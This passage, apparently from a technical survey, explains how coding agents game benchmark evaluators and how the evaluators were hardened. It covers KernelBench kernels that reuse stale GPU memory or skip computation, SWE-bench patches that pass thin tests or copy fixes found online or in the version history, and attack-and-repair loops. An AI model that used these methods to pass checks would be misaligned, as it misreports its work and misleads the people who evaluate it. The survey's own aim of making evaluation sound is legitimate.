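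The separation was also incomplete. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is encouraging, but an agent able to make such a repair could probably also damage its evaluator.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, assume that the agent's code may be hostile. Their benchmark consists of 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 steps, and the agent has to build on its own earlier code. After each step, the benchmark copies the agent's files into a separate container, an isolated environment where the evaluator runs. The main protections are:

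| Protection | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the program from the agent's source code | Passing with a ready-made program that doesn't match the source |
| Run the program as a user with few privileges | Changing the file that holds the score |
| Make the expected answers unreadable to that user | Copying the answers |
| Stop the agent's processes before computing the score | Altering the result from a program left running |
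| Give zero if the build fails, time runs out or too few tests run | Avoiding failed tests by stopping them from running |

Rebuilding from source would not have caught version 114, because the markers were missing from the source code itself. The last protection is more relevant, because in both cases the evaluator needs evidence that a check took place and should not treat missing evidence as a pass. The evaluators in Multi-step SWE also mostly test a program by its external behavior, such as its output or responses to network requests, so they don't depend on a log that the agent can rewrite.

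Zeng and colleagues attacked their own evaluators to find weaknesses. In one early version, a program that could read the expected answers passed 62 of 133 test cases without doing the work. After each successful attack they added a check, then tested it against the attack and also against a correct reference solution, because a strict new check could easily reject honest work. This process covers only the attacks the developers thought of, and they acknowledge that some evaluators may still accept bad solutions or reject good ones.

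An agent's own report is a poor substitute for these checks, even without tampering. Zeng and colleagues examined the final messages from a sample of 2,157 steps. When an agent reported that a step was complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the evaluator failed the step 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Many of these agents had run tests, but they had written the tests themselves and repeated their misreading of the requirements in them.

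## GPU kernels: checking speed and correctness together

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the computing for AI models. Like the TPU kernel that Google's agent tuned, it carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, or several in a row. An agent that rewrites a whole kernel can change its results as well as its speed, so the evaluator has to check both. Agents have found many ways to gain speed by skipping computation that the kernels are supposed to do.

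### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set 250 tasks that most later work on machine-written kernels has used. Each task supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models. One hundred tasks contain a single operation, another hundred contain a short sequence of operations, and fifty contain a complete neural network. The agent writes a replacement for the reference, and the evaluator scores it in two steps:

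1. Generate five random inputs of a fixed size, run both programs on them, and compare the outputs.
2. Time both programs repeatedly. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the new program's time.

The outputs don't have to match exactly, because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. PyTorch's usual comparison accepts a value if

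$$|\text{new} - \text{reference}| \le \tau + \tau\,|\text{reference}|,$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. KernelBench originally used 0.01.

To compare language models, Ouyang and colleagues count the tasks on which a kernel is both correct and fast enough:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}_i \text{ and } \text{speedup}_i > p).$$

With $p = 1$, this is the share of tasks where the new kernel is correct and beats PyTorch.

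### Why a gap in the correctness check is so valuable

An agent that keeps improving one kernel needs a score for every attempt. The obvious choice is

$$\text{score} = \text{correct} \times \text{speedup},$$

where "correct" is 1 if the kernel passes the check and 0 if it fails. The hardware limits how fast an honest kernel can run, but a kernel that skips the computation takes almost no time.

Suppose a correct kernel achieves a speedup of 1.5, while a kernel that does no work achieves 100 but passes the correctness check only 3% of the time. If failures score zero, the second kernel's average score is 3, twice that of the correct one. A search makes the problem worse because it keeps the best result rather than the average. After 100 independent attempts of the second kind, there is a 95% chance that at least one has passed, and it will rank far above every correct kernel.

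The $\text{fast}_p$ measure limits the effect of fake speedups, because a fake speedup of 100 counts no more than a real one of 1.1 if both cross the threshold. But making a kernel faster after it has crossed the threshold doesn't raise its score, so most optimisation loops use the speedup itself.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that translates PyTorch programs into CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, and then evolves the resulting code to run faster. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of kernels "as high as 10–100x faster" than PyTorch's. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a much smaller median speedup of 1.34x across all 250 KernelBench tasks. The agent matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of those tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on the 186.

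Outside users who ran the published kernels couldn't reproduce the gains, and one headline kernel was slower than PyTorch. Sakana AI credits the Twitter user @main_horse with helping to discover that the agent had exploited how the evaluator used memory.

When a program releases a block of GPU memory, the contents stay there until something overwrites them. The next program that asks for a block of the same size may receive the same one. If the evaluator has just run the reference, the memory assigned for a new kernel's output may therefore already hold the right answer, in which case a kernel that writes nothing will pass. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's notes to a revised release of the benchmark, lists this trick among the common ones.

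Lange, Prasad and colleagues had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the tests. If they used the same evaluator for the extra inputs, those runs couldn't have caught this fault, because the reference would have left the correct answer for each input in memory.

Sakana AI amended the report to say that the exploit had worked in "a small percentage of cases". In a fuller statement on 24 February, reprinted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company changed the wording to "a number of cases", added that the agent could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologised to readers and promised a revised paper.

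That paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September, and its abstract has replaced the original claims on Sakana AI's project page. The researchers ran a newer version of the agent on the 200 simpler tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered compromised.

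Some of the excluded speedups were worthless. One task ended with softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the answer was always 1. A kernel that skipped everything before that step ran 124 times as fast as the reference, which adds about 0.6 to a plain average of speedups over 200 tasks. The kernel's output was correct for every possible input, so the fault was in the task.

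Other excluded speedups were real but easy to achieve. In one task, the reference multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. PyTorch carried out the full multiplication, zeros included, while the new kernel multiplied each row by one number and ran 51 times as fast. Lange, Sun and colleagues excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them because a language model had judged the reference inefficient or redundant. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects weak baselines as well as cheating. It also doesn't correct the original median of 1.52, which came from a different run and a different set of tasks.

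### Varying the inputs

KernelBench's narrow range of test inputs also let incorrect kernels pass. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 had exploited this on the ReLU task, which replaces every negative number with zero. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. The model's kernel returned its input unchanged and recorded a 374x speedup.

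Zhang, Yu and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the usual inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Large values can overflow, very small ones can expose faulty divisions, and negative ones catch shortcuts like the ReLU kernel. The negative inputs caught the most failures. The hidden tests are used only to check correctness, and the evaluator still times kernels on the original inputs.

The Stanford lab's revision also lets users draw inputs from several random distributions, including some with occasional extreme values. This is optional, and the tasks still use a single standard distribution by default, so anyone who quotes a score from the revised benchmark should say which inputs they used.

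Researchers disagree about whether to vary the size and shape of the inputs as well. Lange, Sun and colleagues vary both in their benchmark, robust-kbench, because a general-purpose kernel has to handle many shapes. They found that kernels for two simple operations lost speed on shapes that the search had not used, while a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. Zhang, Yu and colleagues keep the shapes fixed, because good programmers often write a kernel for one shape. Varying the shape would also have missed the ReLU shortcut, which applied only to the exact test shape and ran a correct kernel on any other.

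A company that always runs a model at one size loses nothing by using a kernel specialised for that size, but a library author needs tests on many sizes.

### Tolerances and tasks with almost no signal

A loose tolerance can make a correctness check meaningless. If the right answers are all between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes with a tolerance of 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would fail wherever the right answer is more than 0.001 from zero.

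*The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another code-optimising agent, tightened the tolerance to 0.0001. Lange, Sun and colleagues used 0.00001, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 0.001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for a less precise 16-bit format. A very strict tolerance causes false rejects, because many legitimate kernels gain speed by using less precise arithmetic. The right value depends on how much error the surrounding program can tolerate, so a benchmark cannot set one value that is right for every user.

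Tightening the tolerance doesn't help if the correct answer hardly changes with the input. METR removed 43 KernelBench tasks for this and similar faults, such as networks that carried hidden information from one run to the next. The Stanford lab repaired most of the faulty tasks instead. For example, it moved operations that cancelled each other out, and made networks take their stored state as an input and return it as an output.

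A formal proof can cover every input, which removes the need to choose good test inputs. At PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference, researchers presented verified implementations of all 100 single-operation tasks, written almost entirely by coding agents. The evaluator still has to time the kernel, however, and the softmax kernel that always returned 1 would have passed a proof too.

### Confirming that the new kernel did the work

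An evaluator can close the memory loophole by filling the output space with meaningless values before running the candidate. It can also run the reference and the candidate in separate processes, so the candidate never receives the reference's old memory.

A submission can produce correct output without running its new kernel. The Stanford lab found submissions that contained a new CUDA kernel but never called it, and used PyTorch's own operation instead. A profiler can reveal this because it records every kernel the GPU runs, and robust-kbench includes two profilers. FM Agent separately confirmed that its kernels did not depend on PyTorch's built-in operations.

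A program that calls an existing fast library is a good result for a company that just wants faster software, but it should fail a benchmark meant to measure how well a model writes kernels.

### Careful timing

The main processor sends a job to the GPU and continues without waiting. If the evaluator stops its timer before the GPU has finished, the kernel looks faster than it is. The evaluator should wait for all the work on the GPU, including any that the candidate has placed in a separate queue, before stopping the timer.

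The evaluator should also discard the first few runs as warm-up, since they are often slow, and average the rest. *The FM Agent* raised warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and timed runs from 10 to 128. If the timed runs vary independently, the extra ones make the random error in the average about 3.6 times smaller.

On very short tasks, the measured speedup understates how much faster the computation has become, because starting a kernel takes time whatever the kernel does. ReLU originally took 0.013 milliseconds. Suppose starting the kernel took 0.005 of that, and a better kernel halved the other 0.008. The total would fall to 0.009 milliseconds, a speedup of about 1.4, although the computation had become twice as fast. The Stanford lab enlarged the ReLU task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, which makes the startup time negligible. It aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds on every task with one operation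 or a short sequence of operations.

### A fair baseline

The speedup also depends on how well the reference uses the chip. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have circuits that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, in a mode called TF32. PyTorch uses them for 32-bit numbers only if the programmer changes a setting, which KernelBench left off. A kernel could therefore look like a major improvement just by using these circuits.

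In May 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested seven models with the setting on, giving each five attempts per task and counting its fastest correct kernel. With the original tests and baseline, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. With the hidden tests and the fair baseline, they averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed but still beat it on 53% of the tasks, and no other model did better.

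The choice of baseline affected the results more than cheating did. The baseline alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, the hidden tests alone 11.6%, and both 2.4%. On the short sequences of operations, the fair baseline cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. An unfair baseline can therefore make an evaluator greatly overstate progress even without any cheating.

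GPT-5.5 could write fast kernels despite the figure of 0.88. In a 16-bit format, where PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for the same sequences were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. But faster kernels can use more memory, which KernelBench doesn't count. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured memory and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more than PyTorch did.

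### A physical limit on plausible speed

Some claims are impossible on the hardware, and simple arithmetic can expose them without anyone reading the code. A kernel has to perform a certain number of calculations and move a certain amount of data, so its running time can't be less than

$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{peak calculation rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right).$$

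The Stanford lab works out the minimum time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 2-byte numbers on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, a total of 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 million. Its memory can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so this takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. The multiplication also needs about 137 billion calculations, which take about 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of 990 trillion a second. Any kernel timed at less than 0.14 milliseconds hasn't done the full multiplication.

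Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a simple operation like ReLU. Suppose the input is a billion 4-byte numbers. The chip has to read 4 billion bytes and write 4 billion, which takes at least 2.4 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 4 milliseconds, no kernel that does the full computation can be more than 1.7 times as fast, so a reported speedup of 374 must be wrong.

This check catches only large false speedups; in the same example, a false speedup of 1.5 would look plausible. The limit also has to be based on the work the task requires rather than the work the reference does. To multiply a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a diagonal one, the chip has to move only about 67 million bytes, which takes 0.02 milliseconds. A limit based on the reference's full multiplication would be 0.14 milliseconds and could reject a legitimate kernel.

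*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* combines such limits with fixed rules written by experts and a language model that checks for cheating. When the language model flags a new trick with high confidence, the system adds another rule to catch it, which takes little compute to run. In three live competitions to write kernels for AMD chips, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after KernelGuard was added. The contestants may also have changed over that time, and the figures include only detected hacks.

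### One model attacks the evaluator and another repairs it

Most of these repairs came after somebody had noticed a suspicious result. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tried to find the faults first. They began by asking three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work, and the models succeeded on 323 of them, or 16%. They then built a loop with three roles:

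1. A hacker, which is a language model, tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts.
2. A fixer, also a language model, edits the evaluator to block the attack.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new evaluator rejects its solution, the loop discards the edit and tells the fixer why.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or has had ten rounds. The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary agent. Fixers working on different tasks also share their repairs. All 100 single-operation KernelBench tasks use the same evaluator, so a defence found on one task protects the others. The final version for the first task, a matrix multiplication, contained defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own:

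| Defence | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run the reference and the candidate in separate processes | One program reading or slowing down the other |
| Save trusted copies of basic functions before loading the candidate | The candidate replacing functions that the evaluator relies on |
| Block access to the evaluator's running code | The candidate finding and changing the evaluator's data |
| Reject outputs that postpone their computation | Work that happens after the timer stops |
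| Wait for every GPU queue, and vary the warm-up | Work hidden from the timer |
| Choose unpredictable random inputs | Answers prepared in advance |

Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer. Zhong, Segal and colleagues then tested the repaired evaluator against attacks by two stronger models that couldn't see the evaluator's code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%. When they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of tricks that other teams had published, its success rate fell from 62% to 0%.

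Reading the evaluator's code and sharing repairs both helped. Without either, the loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker found no new exploits, and Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded 61% of the time.

These results are strong, but a 0% success rate needs qualification. Each model made 49 attacks without hints, and a true success rate of 6% would still produce no successes in about one in 20 such tests. An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12x, so attacks that faked a smaller speedup were not counted. The researchers also collected the attacks once and rescored them against each version of the evaluator, so the attackers, unlike an agent in a long optimisation run, had no chance to adapt to the new defences.

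### Checking that honest solutions still pass

An evaluator that rejects everything also has an attack success rate of 0%, and the KernelBench loop produced one. The loop's final evaluator rejected every honest kernel that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues used a fixed reference solution as the solver to save time. This solution never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code, although the task instructions recommend it. When a fixer blocked that function, the reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the edit. In one round a fixer tested more widely and repaired the fault, but later rounds copied the faulty version back from the shared pool.

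The researchers then showed the fixer the honest solutions that had failed and asked it to relax the defences responsible. It narrowed the block on access to running code and removed the separate process for each trial. With these changes, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest kernels and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's passed, about the same as with the original evaluator. All the attacks still failed, and the 0% success rates above refer to this relaxed version. Testing against a varied set of honest solutions, instead of a single reference, would have exposed the problem much earlier.

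The loop was less effective on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as configuring a server or debugging a program. Over 77 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17% without hints and from 50% to 39% with hints about known tricks. The tasks differ widely and most need their own tests, so repairing one task's tests protects fewer of the others.

A language model did act as the solver here, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task asked the agent to debug a statistical model, and its new tests compared the agent's intermediate calculations with a reference. This blocked a common trick but also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different method.

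The trade-off is still worthwhile if cheating is common. If half of all attempts were attacks, about 66% of accepted solutions would be honest with the original evaluators and about 80% with the repaired ones. If only one attempt in 100 were an attack, the honest share would be above 99% either way, and the main effect of the repairs would be to reject more good solutions.

Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the evaluator. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the test container, an ordinary deletion looks the same, so the evaluator would need access to the underlying disk to tell the two apart.

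## SWE-bench: unit tests that accept wrong patches

KernelBench can compare a new kernel with a reference program on any input. Bug fixes are harder to compare because two correct fixes may behave differently in details that the bug report doesn't specify. SWE-bench therefore grades a fix with unit tests that the software's developers wrote to check one particular change. When used to grade other fixes, these tests accept some wrong ones and reject some correct ones.

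### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a feature request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the evaluator then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

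- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' own fix. They check that the patch solves the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

Here is an invented example. A project contains this function:

```python
def median(values):
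    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

A user reports that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3, when the median of an even number of values should lie midway between the middle two. The fail-to-pass test expects 2.5 for that list. The pass-to-pass test expects 3 for the list `[5, 1, 3]`. An agent submits this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
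    if len(ordered) % 2 == 0:
        return sum(ordered) / len(ordered)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

For lists of even length, the new function returns the mean of all the values. The patch passes both tests because the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is also 2.5. For `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, the function returns 4 instead of 2.5, so a test with a list like that would have caught the mistake.

### GenProg and patches that delete code

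Researchers ran into this problem long before language models could write patches. GenProg used genetic programming to repair buggy programs and accepted any variant that passed the test suite. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of them didn't pass the tests and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation software. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and equivalent to a single edit that deletes functionality. For instance, if a test fails because a function crashes, deleting the function's contents stops the crash, and the patch passes as long as no test depends on the function's result.

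To see how much the elaborate search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. It produced at least as many patches that passed the tests as the other three systems did, and at least as many correct patches.

Language models propose much better patches than GenProg did, but they sometimes use the same trick. In 2025, CAISI, the AI evaluation centre within NIST, searched records of five models' attempts at 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 5 tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed with a patch that clearly wouldn't work as a real fix. One issue described an assertion (a check built into the code) that failed under certain conditions, and o4-mini disabled the assertion. CAISI found no such cases among the other four models.

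### Screening by 93 developers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because some of the original SWE-bench tasks looked impossible. In 2024 it worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either scale or reported another major problem.

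This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers had flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, which means many tasks had both faults. OpenAI then drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 remaining.

The rule was deliberately strict. If each developer independently and wrongly objected to 10% of good tasks, a panel of three would discard 27% of them. That loss is reasonable when there are tasks to spare. The best open-source agent software running GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Easier tasks explain some of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

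Both questions were about false rejects. A developer who noticed that a test was too easy to satisfy could report it in a free-text field, but no rating covered this problem.

### Wrong patches that still pass

It is therefore unsurprising that some tests that check too little got through. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit from a year later that found 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

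Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for thin tests by having Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that changed the program's behaviour incorrectly but still passed. Out of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it succeeded on 9 in the first round and 5 more in two further rounds, after seeing the logs of its failures, for a total of 14 (about 28.5%). The model calls for the whole audit cost $6. On R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, a single attempt per task succeeded on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result.

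The 28.5% could be too low, since a stronger attacker would probably beat more of the tests. It could also be too high, because running the tests proves only that a patch passes, and the figure assumes that the model made the patches wrong, as instructed. The sample also covered only two of the 12 projects, Django and Astropy, and even a random sample of 49 tasks would leave an uncertainty range of about 18% to 42%.

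Rajan then compared the pass rates of 134 published submissions on hackable and other tasks. Among tasks that the 93 developers had rated as similarly difficult, the pass rate was on average 14 points higher on the 14 hackable tasks than on the 35 others. The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions. If hackability raises a task's pass rate by 14 points and 28.5% of the benchmark's tasks are hackable, it raises the overall score by about 4 points.

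Rajan's 95% range of 11.8 to 16.5 points makes that result look more certain than it is, because it treats the submissions as independent evidence even though all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. If the pass rates of individual tasks vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference in average pass rate between a random group of 14 tasks and a random group of 35 would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so a gap of 14 points could easily be chance. A higher pass rate also doesn't prove that the extra patches were wrong, because the hackable tasks may be easier in ways that the developers' ratings missed.

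A more direct method is to rerun accepted patches against stricter tests. Rajan cites SWE-ABS, which did this and rejected 19.71% of the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. The stricter tests may have rejected some correct patches.

### Writing the missing tests

Rajan also had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches on 11 tasks. A second model judged 10 of the 11 tasks repaired. When Rajan ran 8 of the approved tests on the developers' own fixes, 6 failed. One test required Django's `escape()` function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the opposite. The second model correctly identified what each test was meant to check but did not detect the faulty tests.

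The remedy was to run every new test on the developers' fix before showing the test to the judge. This eliminated 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Letting the model try again raised the number of tasks counted as repaired from 3 to 9. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different kinds of test.

The loop still relied on the judge to decide whether a new test would catch the wrong patch, although running the test on that patch would have shown whether it did. A test that the developers' fix passes may also reject other valid fixes, which is how the repaired KernelBench evaluator came to reject every honest kernel.

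### Correct patches that fail

One task from the original SWE-bench concerned scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. To pass, a patch had to issue a warning that the setting would be removed, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a later discussion. An agent that saw only the issue had almost no chance of passing.

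The 2024 screening was supposed to remove such tasks, but it missed many. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
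|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests for Pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Tests check things the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The developers of SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three issues at once, and the task describes only one of them |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks that no agent could be expected to solve fairly.

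OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks also come from the history of real projects but usually take longer. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI investigators supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher.

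Most of the faults again made the tests reject correct patches. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. The AI investigators judged that tests that checked too little were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. An independent audit of the full set, in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

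These numbers imply a limit on honest scores. Excluding tasks with thin tests, both of OpenAI's reviews found that 23–25% of SWE-bench Pro is broken. An agent that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 77%, but Claude Opus 4.8 has scored 87.1%. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but it also had another way to find out what the tests checked.

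### Answers the agent can look up

The developers' fixes are public, so a language model may have seen them during training. OpenAI tested this by having GPT-5 question other models about each Verified task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of it, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a new setting that the issue didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced it around version 4.1.

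An agent can also find the fix while it works. Many task environments included the project's full version history, including the later change that fixed the bug. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the AI coding company Cursor had a model read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Opus 4.8, without telling it which had passed. Cursor found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent usually found it on the public web, and less often in the version history.

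Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Normal SWE-bench Pro score | Sealed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point. Part of the newer models' apparent progress came from being better at finding answers by searching.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, then it solved about 55% of all the tasks that way. Sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the answer. Copying is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't solve a task, and counting copied answers as failures would have understated how well it can program.

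The sealed scores are not exact either. Blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately use, which makes the drop look larger. Fixes that a model remembers from training still help it. Cursor's filter also let agents reach software package registries, and CAISI and the coding-model company Poolside had seen agents go to such registries for other versions of the code they were meant to fix. Jain notes that the gaps also depend on the prompt, and that telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer.

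Looking up answers can also change how agents rank. Jain lists results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth under normal conditions and last in the sealed environment. An improvement loop that selected agents by their normal scores would have ranked it above nine that did better without access to the answers.

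*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a Poolside training run that gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend and reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent had learned to find the fix in the version history. After the team removed the later history, agents looked on GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and package registries. Telling agents not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but didn't end it.

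Adams and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to judge how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. That seems right for tasks where the agent needs the internet. For a self-contained bug fix, cutting off internet access is simpler and harder to get around. Better tests wouldn't help in either case, because a copy of the developers' fix passes any test that the original passes.

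### Grading where the patch can interfere

SWE-bench applies the agent's patch and runs the tests in the same container. Before grading, it restores the task's test files, which undoes the simplest kind of tampering. CAISI found that all five models it evaluated edited test files on a few tasks, but none of the edits affected a score. A patch can still change the reported results without fixing anything, because SWE-bench relies on test results from a container that the patch can alter.

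*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a coding agent built to find such weaknesses before other agents do. It works out how a benchmark computes its score, looks for known kinds of flaw, and tries to earn the highest score without doing any of the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

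Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes and provide a 30-item checklist for avoiding them. The table pairs each class with one of the checklist's main remedies.

| Flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent and the evaluator share an environment | Run the evaluation code outside the agent's container |
| The agent can reach the reference answers | Keep answers and grading criteria out of the agent's files |
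| The evaluator runs text that the agent wrote | Read it as data and check its format |
| A language-model judge can mistake the agent's text for instructions | Mark the agent's text clearly, and compare the verdict with fixed rules |
| The evaluator accepts loose matches between words or numbers | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| The scoring logic skips part of the check | Run an agent that submits nothing, and investigate any score above zero |
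| The evaluator trusts results that the agent could have changed | Copy the agent's work elsewhere before inspecting it |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | Allow only the access that the task requires |

Running an agent that submits nothing is probably the most useful check on the list for the effort, since anyone can do it in an afternoon. Another item is to count crashed tasks in the total. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20, leaving out the crashes raises its score from 40% to 50%.

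Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat. Fifty flawed tasks out of 500 can add at most 10 points to a score, but one isolation failure can add every point the agent didn't earn.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of these four were still exploitable, and WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks left.

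SWE-bench Verified was still easy to exploit after its repair. Wang and colleagues say that when the agent's work and the evaluator share an environment, the design itself has to change. That is especially difficult for unit tests, because a Python test normally imports the code it checks and runs in the same process. An evaluator can avoid this by testing a program only from outside, as Multi-step SWE mostly does, but then it can't call an internal function like `median` directly.

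BenchJack shows what a determined attacker can achieve, and says little about how often ordinary agents attack their evaluators.

### Where the two benchmarks stand

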